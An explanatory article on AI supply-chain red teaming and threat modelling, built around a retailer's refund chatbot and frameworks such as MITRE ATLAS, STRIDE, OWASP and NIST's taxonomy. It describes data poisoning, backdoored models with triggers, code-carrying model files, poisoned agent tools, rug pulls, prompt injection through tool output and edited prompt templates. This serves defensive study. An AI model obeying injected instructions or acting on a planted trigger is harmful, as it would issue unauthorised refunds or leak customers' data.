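# AI red teaming for supply-chain security and its use of threat-modelling frameworks

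## AI supply chains, red teaming and threat modelling

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) do not build all of it themselves. They download a pre-trained model, buy data to fine-tune it, install third-party software and connect the result to outside services. The AI supply chain consists of these outside parts (data, models, software, hardware, containers and agent tools) and the routes by which they arrive. An attacker who tampers with one part can reach every organisation that uses it without breaking into any of them.

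AI red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs act as an adversary against an AI system and report what they find. A supply-chain red team examines what a hostile supplier, or someone posing as a supplier, could do. No team has time to try every attack, so it works from a threat model, which is a structured account of what needs protection, who might attack it, how, and with what access.

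### One chatbot and its suppliers

A retailer building a chatbot to answer customers' questions about orders and refunds might start with a language model from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people download models and datasets. The retailer then relies on several parties. The developer trained the model and chose the training data, which the retailer will probably never see. The uploader may be the developer or someone who altered a copy. The hub's operator decides what checks an upload must pass.

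Next the engineers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples so that it picks up the retailer's policies and tone. They buy sample conversations from a data vendor, which may have paid contractors to write them.

The model also needs software. One package loads the model file, another (an orchestration library) passes text between the model and the rest of the system, and both depend on further packages whose maintainers the retailer does not know. The engineers get much of this software in a container, a ready-made bundle of programs and settings that another party published. It all runs on a cloud company's processors, with drivers and firmware from the chip maker. The chatbot also uses a courier's parcel-tracking service, an email sender and a payment firm's refund function. The chatbot's output determines when it calls these tools, and their owners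 can change them at any time.

Slides by Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), show much the same layout for company chatbots in general, with an orchestration library, external applications, and data from documents, databases and the web. The retailer controls its order database, its instructions to the model and its choice of suppliers, while other people control the rest.

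The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), a signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, sorts the parts of an AI supply chain into five groups: data, models, software, infrastructure and hardware, and third-party services. It published this guidance in October 2025 and reissued it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The directorate's summary of the changes, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists performance tests for models and a quarantine for outside data among the additions. The eight agencies now also advise organisations to do threat modelling and to require an AI bill of materials, a list of the models, datasets and software that make up an AI system.

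The agencies also became more careful with numbers. In the original version, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), the directorate cited research in which around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The March version changed this to "several organisations". The agencies gave no reason, but the vaguer wording seems wise because a company can only report poisoning it has noticed, and the same guidance describes poisoning as hard to detect.

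Agent tools, the outside programs that a model can call to look something up or take an action, have no group of their own in the guidance. The retailer would have to file its refund function under third-party services, which somewhat understates the risk. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which describes the work of Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out that tools and higher privileges give attackers more ways in and make a successful attack more damaging.

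### How a component goes bad

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A dishonest contractor at the data vendor could poison the retailer's sample conversations. The model may perform worse overall, or it may misbehave only when the input contains a particular feature. Tampering is hard to spot in large datasets, especially if it happened before anyone downstream copied the data.

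A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model, and the trigger is the input that sets it off. An attacker can plant one by poisoning the training data or by altering the finished model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Without the trigger the model performs normally, so a retailer could run thousands of trial conversations and see nothing odd. The Australian Signals Directorate distinguishes backdoors from two cruder kinds of model poisoning, one that degrades the whole model and one that damages its handling of particular categories.

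A malicious model file can harm the retailer's computers before the chatbot answers any questions. Developers pack a model into a portable file to share it, a step known as serialisation, and some file formats can carry program code along with the model's parameters. That code runs when an engineer loads the file. Formats that cannot execute code prevent this, and the directorate sees few significant downsides to them. Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the parameters, where antivirus software may not scan.

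Attacks through compromised packages work much the same way in AI systems as in other software. An attacker takes over a package, or publishes one under a nearly identical name, and waits for somebody to install it. AI systems are exposed largely because they need so many packages.

A tampered agent tool might return false data or pass customers' details to an outsider. It might also return text that the model reads as data but obeys as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that encounters a scammer's hidden instruction in a message it was supposed to summarise. They attribute the weakness to language models' difficulty in distinguishing a system's instructions from a user's data. A parcel-tracking service could send similar instructions to the retailer's chatbot, which has a refund function.

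### From war games to AI

Red teaming began in the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in the name to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces the enemy. The modern practice took shape in the United States in the 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the government in which a red team played the Soviet Union.

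Majumdar and colleagues date red teaming's move into computing to the National Security Agency in the 1980s, and the name "tiger team" for groups of hired attackers to the 1990s. Both dates look too late. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints a 1974 US Air Force report on an attempt to break the security of the Multics operating system. That report already discusses tiger teams and earlier penetration exercises on other systems.

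The Multics work also included what may be the earliest red-team exercise on a software supply chain. The team planted a harmless trap door (an older term for a backdoor) in a development system at MIT to test whether quality assurance would catch it and whether the manufacturer, Honeywell, would ship it to customers. Honeywell shipped it to a machine in the basement of the Pentagon. Although the published report contained a hint, nobody found the trap door until roughly a year later, when an audit at a General Motors site turned up an odd error. On an older processor, the team had tried a trap door that opened only with a password or key, so that ordinary testing would not set it off by accident. A backdoored AI model poses the same problem, with a trigger in place of the password.

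AI red teaming grew out of this tradition and then spread beyond it. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 from existing security efforts, and the team at first looked for conventional software flaws and for inputs that fool a model. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes how the term came to include provoking a chatbot into hateful, pornographic or false answers, as over 2,000 volunteers did at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. NIST's glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which is broad enough to cover both activities and many others. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC registered a project on AI red teaming in April 2025, and its scope lists definitions first.

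### Neighbouring methods

Red teaming is closely related to penetration testing. NIST's glossary defines *penetration testing* as a test in which assessors, usually under specific constraints, try to defeat the security features of a system. It defines a *red team* as a group that emulates a potential adversary against an enterprise's whole security posture and also demonstrates what works for the defenders. The two overlap, since NIST's security control on penetration testing, reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense in *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, also calls for testers to duplicate the actions of adversaries. Roughly, a penetration tester looks for holes in a given target, while a red team pursues a goal, such as obtaining the retailer's customer records, and may go through the data vendor if that is easier and the rules of engagement (the agreed limits of the exercise) allow it.

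A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a score. Bullwinkel and colleagues object to treating benchmarks as red teaming because they can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. A malware scan searches files for signs of malicious code. Provenance is a verifiable record of where a component came from and whether anyone has changed it. Provenance checks typically rely on a checksum or digital signature. The Australian Signals Directorate cautions that a match proves only that the file is the one its source published. If somebody tampered with the file before publication, the tampered version will still pass the check.

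The table pairs each method with the flaws it suits. The pairings follow from how the methods work and are not measurements.

| Method | Supply-chain flaws it suits | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance check | A file that someone swapped or altered after publication | Tampering at the source |
| Malware scan | Model files and packages with recognisable malicious code | New hiding methods; poisoned behaviour, which needs no malicious code |
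| Benchmark | Poisoning that lowers general performance | A backdoor whose trigger is absent from the questions |
| Penetration test | Vulnerable packages, exposed servers, tools with excessive permissions | Suppliers outside the agreed target; most hidden model behaviour |
| Red teaming | Attacks that combine several parts, such as a tampered tool and a careless permission | Routes missing from the threat model; triggers nobody thinks to try |

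Paying a red team to find a file that a scanner would catch in seconds makes little sense. The Georgetown think tank CSET warns regulators in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* against using the term for all AI testing, since red teaming is a single phase in a broader process.

### The four questions of a threat model

*What is being protected?* For the retailer, this would include customer records, the power to issue refunds, its servers, and the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, provides a common vocabulary. According to the OECD's summary, it sorts attacks by whether they harm a system's availability, integrity or privacy, by what the attacker can do and reach, and by how much the attacker knows about the way the model learns.

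A threat model should identify who might harm the system. A criminal who uploads malicious models to a hub and waits for victims is not targeting the retailer in particular, but a contractor with a grudge is, and so is a customer who wants a refund for something he never bought. Bullwinkel and colleagues also list harmless users as actors, because a system can fail without anyone attacking it.

The threat model has to name the component where the harm starts and the steps by which it reaches the asset being protected. Public catalogues of known attacks help teams identify these routes, and the main one for AI is MITRE's ATLAS.

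Black-box testers or attackers see only inputs and outputs, while those with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals. Grey-box access lies in between; IEEE's *Penetration Testing* gives a low-privilege user account as an example. Access is harder to classify in a supply chain because it can differ between components. An attacker who poisoned the vendor's data may never see the finished chatbot but has still changed its internals. Anyone can download the base model from the hub and study it with white-box access. The retailer's testers can inspect that model too, but they have only black-box access to the parcel-tracking service, and they can't tell from the model's parameters what data went into it.

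Teams can answer these questions in a different order. Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the possible impact and work backwards to the paths that could lead there, which in their experience makes useful findings more likely. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) list the threat model, the specific vulnerability sought and the criteria for success among the questions to settle for any exercise.

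The threat model also lets testers measure coverage, the share of listed threats that a test has exercised. If the retailer lists twelve routes and its testers try nine, coverage is 75%. This figure does not account for routes missing from the list.

### A branch of security or a separate discipline?

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and that the two should merge. Attackers take the easiest way in, whether through a model or ordinary software, so a team that tests only one of the two fails to imitate them. Their evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of conventional software. Because this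 is a count of publications, it may understate what company teams do; Microsoft's, for example, tests for both kinds of weakness.

They argue that security has practices that AI red teaming lacks: rules of engagement, profiles of real attackers, well-maintained tools and coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the affected suppliers agree on who learns of it and when. They cite a flaw that let outsiders extract training data from models. The finders told OpenAI, which patched it, but Google later released models with the same flaw.

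Sinha and colleagues report that people on the other side see AI as different in kind from software. These people want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties, and fear that the structures used in security would not suit a rapidly changing field. A programmer can often fix a software bug with a few lines of code, whereas many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues accept this, but answer that security practitioners have dealt with unfixable flaws before, such as the Spectre weakness in processors, by containing the damage.

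Gillespie and colleagues object that red teaming resembles the early years of content moderation, when social media companies let their own engineers judge what was harmful, and those engineers underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. Their comparison raises the questions of who decides what counts as a failure and how the work affects the people who do it. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to borrow more from cybersecurity, but they also want red teams to challenge a project's assumptions from the start, including whether it needs AI at all.

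The security camp seems to have the better case on supply chains. Checking whether a model file runs hidden code requires no judgement about values, and security teams already know how to handle packages, signatures and permissions. Their case is weaker for poisoned data. To tell whether a vendor's conversations are malicious, biased or merely bad, someone has to know what the chatbot should have said, and a team without machine-learning expertise would struggle to recognise a backdoored model. Sinha and colleagues would add such experts to the security team. That would settle who does the testing, but not how to disclose a flaw in an openly published model, where the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

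## How ATLAS and other frameworks describe attacks on the supply chain

If the retailer's engineers listed possible attacks from memory, they would mostly list ones they had already heard of. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, gives them a public catalogue to start from. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of what attackers do in ordinary computer networks.

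### How the catalogue works

In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a system (Initial Access) or stealing data from it (Exfiltration). A technique is a way of reaching that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. The catalogue also contains mitigations, which are defences, and case studies. Each case study describes one attack and gives its date, its target and, if known, the attacker.

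The July 2026 release of ATLAS has 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations. Fourteen tactics have counterparts in ATT&CK, and the other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, are specific to AI. AI Model Access ranges from querying a public chatbot to full knowledge of a model's internals. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as poisoning a model or training a substitute model to test attacks on.

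MITRE tags each technique with the systems it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or "Enterprise" for general computing) and gives it a maturity level. A technique is "Feasible" if the evidence for it comes from research, "Demonstrated" if the evidence comes from a red-team exercise, and "Realized" if somebody has used the technique in a real incident.

In an email theft in September 2025, an attacker registered a software package under the name of Postmark, an email delivery company, and published a working tool that let AI agents send messages through it. Once the package had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the attacker released a new version that sent a hidden copy of every message to the attacker's own address. In ATLAS's terms, the attacker published a poisoned agent tool, gained access through the supply chain, waited to make the malicious change (a "rug pull") and exfiltrated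 data through the tool. Because a single attack can use at least four techniques, as this one did, the number of techniques doesn't show how many separate dangers there are.

### Growth since 2020

ATLAS began as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE, Microsoft and several other organisations released in October 2020. The matrix arranged attacks on machine learning (ML) in ATT&CK's format so that security analysts would find the layout familiar. MITRE relaunched it as ATLAS in June 2021.

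The current ATLAS data file has a creation date of 23 October 2020, as do seven of its case studies. They include Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to be abusive in 2016, and three exercises by red teams at Microsoft and MITRE. None of the seven involves a component that an outside supplier had tampered with.

The entries' creation dates roughly show how the catalogue has grown. The table includes only entries still in the July 2026 file.

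| Year of creation | New techniques and sub-techniques | Running total | Running total of mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| 2022 | 4 | 63 | 0 |
| 2023 | 18 | 81 | 19 |
| 2024 | 2 | 83 | 20 |
| 2025 | 62 | 145 | 35 |
| 2026, to July | 33 | 178 | 37 |

These totals differ from those a reader would have found in the catalogue at the time. The numbering has gaps (there is no technique 0019 or 0058, for example), which suggests that MITRE has retired or merged some entries. At least one date is also wrong, since the case study of a December 2022 attack on the AI framework PyTorch has a creation date of February 2022.

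More than half of the entries in ATLAS (95) date from 2025 or 2026, and 26 of those apply only to AI agents. The tactics have changed much less. The latest additions are Privilege Escalation and Credential Access (2023), Command and Control (2024) and Lateral Movement (2025), all of which ATT&CK already had.

Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from the Secure AI project, which MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started with its member companies in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, credit the project with helping to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. They thank 16 organisations, including five banks and several security vendors but no model hubs. Because ATLAS depends on contributions, it reflects what its contributors encounter, so the surge in agent techniques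 may reflect what banks and software companies were deploying as well as what attackers were doing.

### AI Supply Chain Compromise, part by part

The main ATLAS entry for supply chains is the technique AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010). MITRE defines it as gaining initial access "by compromising the unique portions of the AI supply chain". The attacker may need further access to complete the attack. With a backdoored model, for example, someone still has to supply an input containing the trigger.

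The technique has six sub-techniques.

| Sub-technique | What the attacker tampers with | Maturity level | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors and devices that run models | Feasible | May 2021 |
| AI Software | Frameworks, packages, configuration files, example notebooks | Realized | May 2021 |
| Data | Public datasets, or labels that an outside service adds to private data | Realized | May 2021 |
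| Model | A model that the victim downloads, often to fine-tune it | Realized | May 2021 |
| Container Registry | A stored container image, replaced under its existing name | Demonstrated | April 2024 |
| AI Agent Tool | The definition, code or responses of a tool that an agent calls | Realized | March 2026 |

The hardware entry is two sentences long and cites no sources. Its low grade, "Feasible", means that MITRE has no exercise or incident to support a higher one, not that an attack would be difficult or the damage small. Because the retailer can't inspect its cloud provider's processors, the grade should give it little reassurance.

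AI Software is the broadest of the six. It covers hijacked packages, look-alike packages, and packages that attackers register under names that language models tend to invent when asked for recommendations. It also includes the PyTorch attack, in which people who installed the framework's pre-release version on Linux during five days in December 2022 could receive a malicious package with the same name as one of its real dependencies.

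The real-world evidence for attacks on data is less clear. Among the older case studies, the best candidate is an episode on VirusTotal, a site where people share suspected malware. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed a burst of submissions from one ransomware family and found that somebody had used a tool to generate mutated copies. Some of the copies could not run but were still classified as the same ransomware. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and gives no motive. This episode is very different from a contractor slipping poisoned conversations into a dataset that the retailer has paid for.

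The container entry has firmer measurements but describes a less complete attack. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 misconfigured private registries (stores of container images) on the internet, and outsiders could write to about 70% of them. MITRE's summary describes what an attacker could have done with that access, but not a case in which a victim used a tampered image.

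Agent tools, which have no group of their own in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, now have an unusually detailed set of entries. A separate technique called AI Agent Tool Poisoning distinguishes three places where the tampering can sit:

- In the tool's definition, the text that tells the model what the tool does and how to call it (Demonstrated).
- In the tool's code, which can do something extra while appearing to work normally (Realized, as in the Postmark case).
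- In the responses that the tool sends back to the model (Feasible).

MITRE separates all of these from a fourth situation, in which an uncompromised tool passes on malicious text from somewhere else. The distinction determines who has to fix the problem. Suppose a customer writes hidden instructions into a delivery note, and the courier's tracking service returns the note to the retailer's chatbot. The courier has done nothing wrong, and switching couriers would not help. But if the courier's tool itself has been malicious since the last update, the retailer should replace it.

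### Before and after delivery

Other techniques cover what an attacker does before a component reaches the victim. Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, which MITRE added in July 2026, has sub-techniques for datasets (Demonstrated), models (Realized) and agent tools (Realized). MITRE rates the Data sub-technique of AML.T0010 as Realized, so a team looking up "poisoned data" could find two different grades depending on which entry it opened. The two grades are compatible, since an attacker can contaminate a shared source without publishing a dataset, as in the VirusTotal episode.

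AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (Realized) describes the delayed change in the Postmark case. MITRE reasons that organisations look hardest at a component when they are deciding whether to adopt it, so an attacker does better to pass that inspection with a harmless component and make it malicious later. A related technique, AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (Demonstrated), covers attackers who first collect real downloads, favourable ratings and a record of legitimate projects. Many buyers probably vet a supplier once and then accept its updates automatically, and both techniques weaken that approach.

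The July 2026 release also added an attack that alters a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. MITRE calls it Modify Prompt Construction Logic and rates it as Demonstrated. Some model files include templates that assemble the model's input text, and an attacker who edits a template can insert instructions into every conversation. Comparing only the parameters with the developer's original would not detect the edit.

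### What lies behind the maturity levels

Of the 178 techniques and sub-techniques in the July 2026 file, 18 are Feasible (10%), 92 are Demonstrated (52%) and 68 are Realized (38%). Each case study is labelled as an exercise or an incident, and the first 58 include 40 exercises and 18 incidents. ATLAS therefore describes more attacks by researchers and red teams than by criminals or hostile states.

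The Realized share overstates how much is known about attacks on AI itself. Twenty-two of the 68 Realized entries carry only the Enterprise tag. These include phishing, stolen accounts, insecurely stored passwords and malicious packages, most of which security teams were dealing with long before AI catalogues existed. They belong in ATLAS because attackers use them against organisations with AI systems, but they are not evidence that anyone has poisoned a model.

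The same problem appears within individual techniques. Manipulate AI Model, the parent technique for tampering with a model, is graded Realized, and so is its sub-technique Embed Malware, which means hiding malicious code in a model file. But another sub-technique, Poison AI Model, which means changing the parameters so that the model behaves differently, is only graded Demonstrated. Real attackers have put malware in model files, and MITRE has a case study of such files on Hugging Face. For poisoned parameters, the best-known case study is PoisonGPT, in which researchers from Mithril Security altered an open model to give one false fact and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

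The Model sub-technique of AML.T0010 covers both kinds of tampering under a single grade, "Realized". The more specific entries do not support the conclusion that criminals are distributing backdoored language models, though a reader could easily draw it from that grade.

The difference has two possible explanations, and the catalogue cannot show which is right. Attackers may prefer malware because it gives them control of a computer at once, whereas a poisoned model has to reach the right victim and then receive the right input. Or they may also be poisoning models without anyone noticing, since a backdoored model mostly gives normal answers, while malware leaves files and network connections that investigators can find. If the second explanation is right, a low grade is hard to interpret, because the attacks that are best at avoiding detection will also be the slowest to reach Realized.

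MITRE's labels also group together different kinds of activity. "Exercise", for example, covers authorised red-team work, university research and demonstrations on unsuspecting users. In January 2026 a security researcher published a poisoned add-on for ClawdBot, a personal AI assistant now called OpenClaw. Sixteen people downloaded and ran it within eight hours, and the researcher used the access only to warn them. MITRE labels this an exercise, although the 16 users hadn't agreed to take part.

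The cases ATLAS labels "incidents" include attacks that failed and one with no malicious attacker. In July 2025, somebody inserted destructive instructions into an extension for Amazon's coding assistant. Amazon distributed the altered extension, but a syntax error stopped the code from running. Another incident involves a malware prototype whose prompt injection failed on every model its discoverers tested. In a third, the "actor" is a group of researchers who found that the facial-recognition company Clearview AI had left its source code exposed.

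A maturity level is therefore best read as a record of the strongest kind of evidence that MITRE has filed, not as an estimate of frequency, likelihood or harm. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter on the ATLAS website that sorts techniques by maturity and helps users to prioritise "emerging versus mature threats". The filter seems useful for a team with only a week, but keeping only the Realized entries would discard 110 of the 178 entries, including those for poisoned parameters, container registries and hardware.

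### One poisoned model in five frameworks

Other frameworks categorise the same attacks differently. Suppose somebody posing as the developer of a popular language model has uploaded an altered copy to a hub, and the retailer has built its chatbot on it. The model works well, but when a customer's message contains a certain trigger, it approves a refund that it should refuse.

| Framework | Main purpose | Where the poisoned model appears |
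|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | Recording how attackers behave towards AI systems | Poison AI Model; Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts; AI Supply Chain Compromise |
| ATT&CK | Recording how attackers behave in computer networks generally | Supply Chain Compromise, if the file runs malicious code |
| STRIDE | Finding threats in a particular design | Tampering, spoofing and elevation of privilege |
| OWASP lists | Telling developers about the most important risks | Supply Chain; Data and Model Poisoning |
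| NIST taxonomy | Defining terms and classifying attacks | Model poisoning that violates integrity |

ATLAS describes the attack as a sequence. The attacker poisons the model, publishes it, gains access when the retailer downloads it, and causes financial harm. The sequence has a small gap, because MITRE tags the sub-technique Insert Backdoor Trigger as applying only to predictive AI, such as image classifiers. A team that filtered the catalogue for generative AI would not see it, and would have to describe the customer's message using a more general entry on crafting prompts.

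**ATT&CK** is much larger than ATLAS and draws on different evidence. Version 20 came out on 13 October 2026, and according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its enterprise networks section has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. It also records 178 groups of attackers and 57 campaigns, and a defender can look up a group to see which techniques it uses. ATLAS has little of this information, and the attacker in many of its incidents is listed as unknown.

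ATT&CK has its own Supply Chain Compromise technique, which covers tampering with software, dependencies and hardware. It would fit a model file that installed malware on the retailer's servers. It fits the refund backdoor poorly because nobody broke into anything in the usual sense. The retailer installed the model, and the model's parameters produced the behaviour. Version 20 of ATT&CK added techniques focused on AI, so the boundary between ATT&CK and ATLAS is moving. For now, a supply-chain red team needs both, since the retailer's packages, accounts and servers are as exposed as its model.

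**STRIDE**, by contrast, starts from a diagram of the team's own system. For each part, the team asks which of six threats could occur: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that you did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers that you should not have). Two Microsoft engineers, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, devised STRIDE in 1999 as a memory aid, using the threats' initials. In the example, the uploader's false identity is spoofing, the altered parameters are tampering, and the unauthorised refund is elevation of privilege.

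Because STRIDE contains no list of past attacks, a team using it can find threats that nobody has recorded. But it does not help the team judge whether a threat is realistic, and an engineer who has never heard of backdoored models will not learn about them from the word "tampering". AI variants of STRIDE are meant to supply the missing knowledge. With STRIDE-AI, which Lara Mauri and Ernesto Damiani introduced in 2021, a team goes through the assets of a machine-learning system, such as its training data and trained model, considers how each could fail, and relates the failures to STRIDE's six categories. Microsoft's 2019 guidance on threat modelling for AI adds questions about where training data comes from and how a team would notice if somebody had poisoned it.

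**The OWASP lists** are shorter and aimed at developers. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes top-ten lists of security risks with advice on preventing them. Its 2025 list for language-model applications ranks Supply Chain third and Data and Model Poisoning fourth. The retailer's model belongs under Supply Chain because of how it arrived, and also under Data and Model Poisoning because of what is wrong with it. A separate list for agent applications has an entry on agentic supply chains, which also covers tools and other agents. The lists are short enough for a developer to remember but far too general for planning a test, since "Supply Chain" could mean any of the six sub-techniques of AML.T0010.

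**NIST's taxonomy** is the most useful of the five for stating exactly what an attacker can do. The 2025 edition classifies the refund backdoor as model poisoning. The attack happens before deployment, violates the system's integrity, and requires control over the model's parameters. This description doesn't depend on a particular website or incident, so it should stay accurate longer than a catalogue entry. However, it gives a red team less practical detail than an ATLAS case study, which sets out the attacker's steps.

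NIST published a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy (SP 2400-102) on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The authors now include researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. They present it as a common language for later standards and practice guides to build on, so its terms may well appear in those guides even if few red teams read the taxonomy itself.

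Because of these differences, teams testing the same poisoned model could report one finding under NIST's scheme, two under OWASP's and four or more under ATLAS's. All of these counts would be correct, but they could not be compared, and coverage scores have the same problem.

For supply chains, the best starting point is probably a STRIDE-style diagram, because teams tend to overlook components before they overlook techniques. If the retailer has forgotten that its chatbot uses a courier's tool, it won't find that tool in a catalogue of attacks. Once the diagram shows the components, ATLAS is the better source of ideas about what could happen to each.

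### Old attacks and missing instructions

ATLAS is often criticised for lagging behind new attacks. Each entry needs evidence, which takes time to appear, so attackers can use a new technique before it is listed. A team that tests only what is in the catalogue can therefore miss newer attacks.

This criticism is partly unfair. If ATLAS listed only attacks that criminals had already carried out, it would have 68 techniques and sub-techniques instead of 178, and even the 18 Feasible ones give defenders some warning. Still, MITRE can include an attack only after somebody has thought of it and published it.

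MITRE has responded mainly by working faster. Cunningham and Dotter report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases and that Secure AI helped produce the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report, a format for analysing new incidents quickly. They also say contributors can now propose new entries more easily.

The dates in the data file show roughly how long attacks take to enter the catalogue. Four case studies about OpenClaw were added on 6 February 2026, between 3 and 12 days after the events they describe. The Postmark theft and the sabotage of Amazon's coding assistant each took about six months to appear. A case study of Storm-2139, a group that sold ways around the safeguards on Microsoft's AI services, arrived in June 2026, a year and a half after the date MITRE gives for the attack. Monthly releases shorten the wait once an entry is ready, but they do little to shorten the time before somebody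 writes one.

ATLAS added the AI Agent Tool sub-technique in March 2026, although researchers had demonstrated poisoned tools in April 2025 and the Postmark attacker had used one that September. Before the addition, a red team that relied on the sub-techniques of AML.T0010 would have found no specific entry for the parcel-tracking service and would have had to file it under software.

The other complaint is that ATLAS describes what might happen to organisations but not what they should do about it. The oldest mitigations in the current file date from April 2023, almost two years after the launch. There are now 37, mostly short descriptions. Several apply directly to supply chains: code signing, checksums for models and datasets, malware scanning, records of where data came from, and an AI bill of materials. MITRE indicates when in development each mitigation applies and whether it is a matter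 of policy or technology, but does not rank them, set a minimum, or explain how an organisation could show that it had done enough.

Some of the advice is also hard to follow. The Validate AI Model mitigation rightly recommends "testing for backdoor triggers" but gives no method for finding a trigger that the tester doesn't already know. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a checksum cannot detect tampering that happened before publication.

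ATLAS does not prescribe controls, and it is debatable whether this is a fault. If it did, it would have to decide what a hospital, a bank and a small retailer each ought to do, and it would become a standard, which requires negotiation. NIST and others already produce standards. A stronger complaint is that people use ATLAS as though it were a standard by treating a filled-in matrix as proof of security, which MITRE can discourage but can't prevent.

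The most procedural entry in ATLAS so far is a mitigation called AI Red Team, added on 21 July 2026. In several hundred words, it explains how to scope, carry out and report an exercise. It tells teams to use ATLAS to identify relevant behaviour, but also to document gaps in their threat model and repeat the work as threats and systems change. MITRE has also begun to build software that imitates attacks automatically. Cunningham and Dotter say the initial scenarios included prompt injection against company chatbots, but they mention none for supply-chain attacks.

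## How a red team plans and reports a test with a framework

A red team can't try every ATLAS technique on every part of the retailer's chatbot, so it has to choose. Several organisations have published guides to choosing attacks and running the test. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divides generative AI testing into four areas: the model, its implementation (such as filters and the documents it draws on), the surrounding system, and its behaviour in use. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has 15 steps, starting with management's decision to set up a red team and ending with a follow-up after the repairs. For AI agents, the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* refers readers to a separate guide that the Exchange wrote with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

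The number of steps varies between these guides, but the order is much the same. The team identifies the system's components, chooses attacks, agrees on limits for the test, runs it, reports the results, and tests again after the repairs.

### Listing and drawing the components

The Japan AI Safety Institute advises the team to start with system and network diagrams and, if the organisation has one, an AI bill of materials. The team then sorts every component into commercial services, open-source software and in-house work, and notes the version and permissions of each plug-in and library. The retailer has a fine-tuned open model, open-source packages in someone else's container, and three commercial services for parcels, email and payments.

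The sorting largely determines how closely testers can examine each component. A commercial service usually allows only black-box testing, and its terms may limit the number of queries testers can make and the logs they can see. The institute therefore recommends choosing black-box or white-box testing separately for each one.

In the institute's worked example, the team leaves training and fine-tuning data out of the test because the makers of commercial models may not disclose that data. This is realistic, but it's an awkward omission for supply-chain work, since poisoned data would enter through the part that nobody examines. The OWASP AI Exchange has a good rule for such cases, which is to report untested threat categories explicitly and treat gaps in coverage as findings.

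Next the team draws a diagram of how information moves. The institute suggests looking at what happens to the model's output, which sources the model consults, and where its training data comes from. For example, if the retailer later fine-tunes the chatbot on its conversations with customers, every customer becomes a supplier of training data. The diagram would show this with an arrow from the chat log back to the model, whereas an inventory of purchased components would omit it.

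ATLAS is of little use so far, because no public catalogue lists the retailer's own components. The engineers have to find them.

### Choosing an adversary and its techniques

The institute lists three places an attack can come from: the internet, an office or development site, and a data centre. Its list of possible attackers includes outsiders, contractors, employees and privileged administrators. Supply-chain attackers fit this scheme rather badly. A dishonest contractor at the data vendor, for example, does not need access to the retailer's network, because the retailer collects the poisoned conversations itself. For these attackers, the team should probably treat each delivery route as an access point.

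Once the team has a diagram and an adversary, it can look up the relevant techniques in the catalogue. It would check the Data sub-technique of AI Supply Chain Compromise for the vendor's conversations, the Container Registry sub-technique for the container, and AI Agent Tool Poisoning and the rug pull for the parcel-tracking service. For organisations that train their own models, *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) similarly matches ATLAS techniques to the stages of machine learning operations (MLOps), the process of collecting data and then training, deploying and monitoring models.

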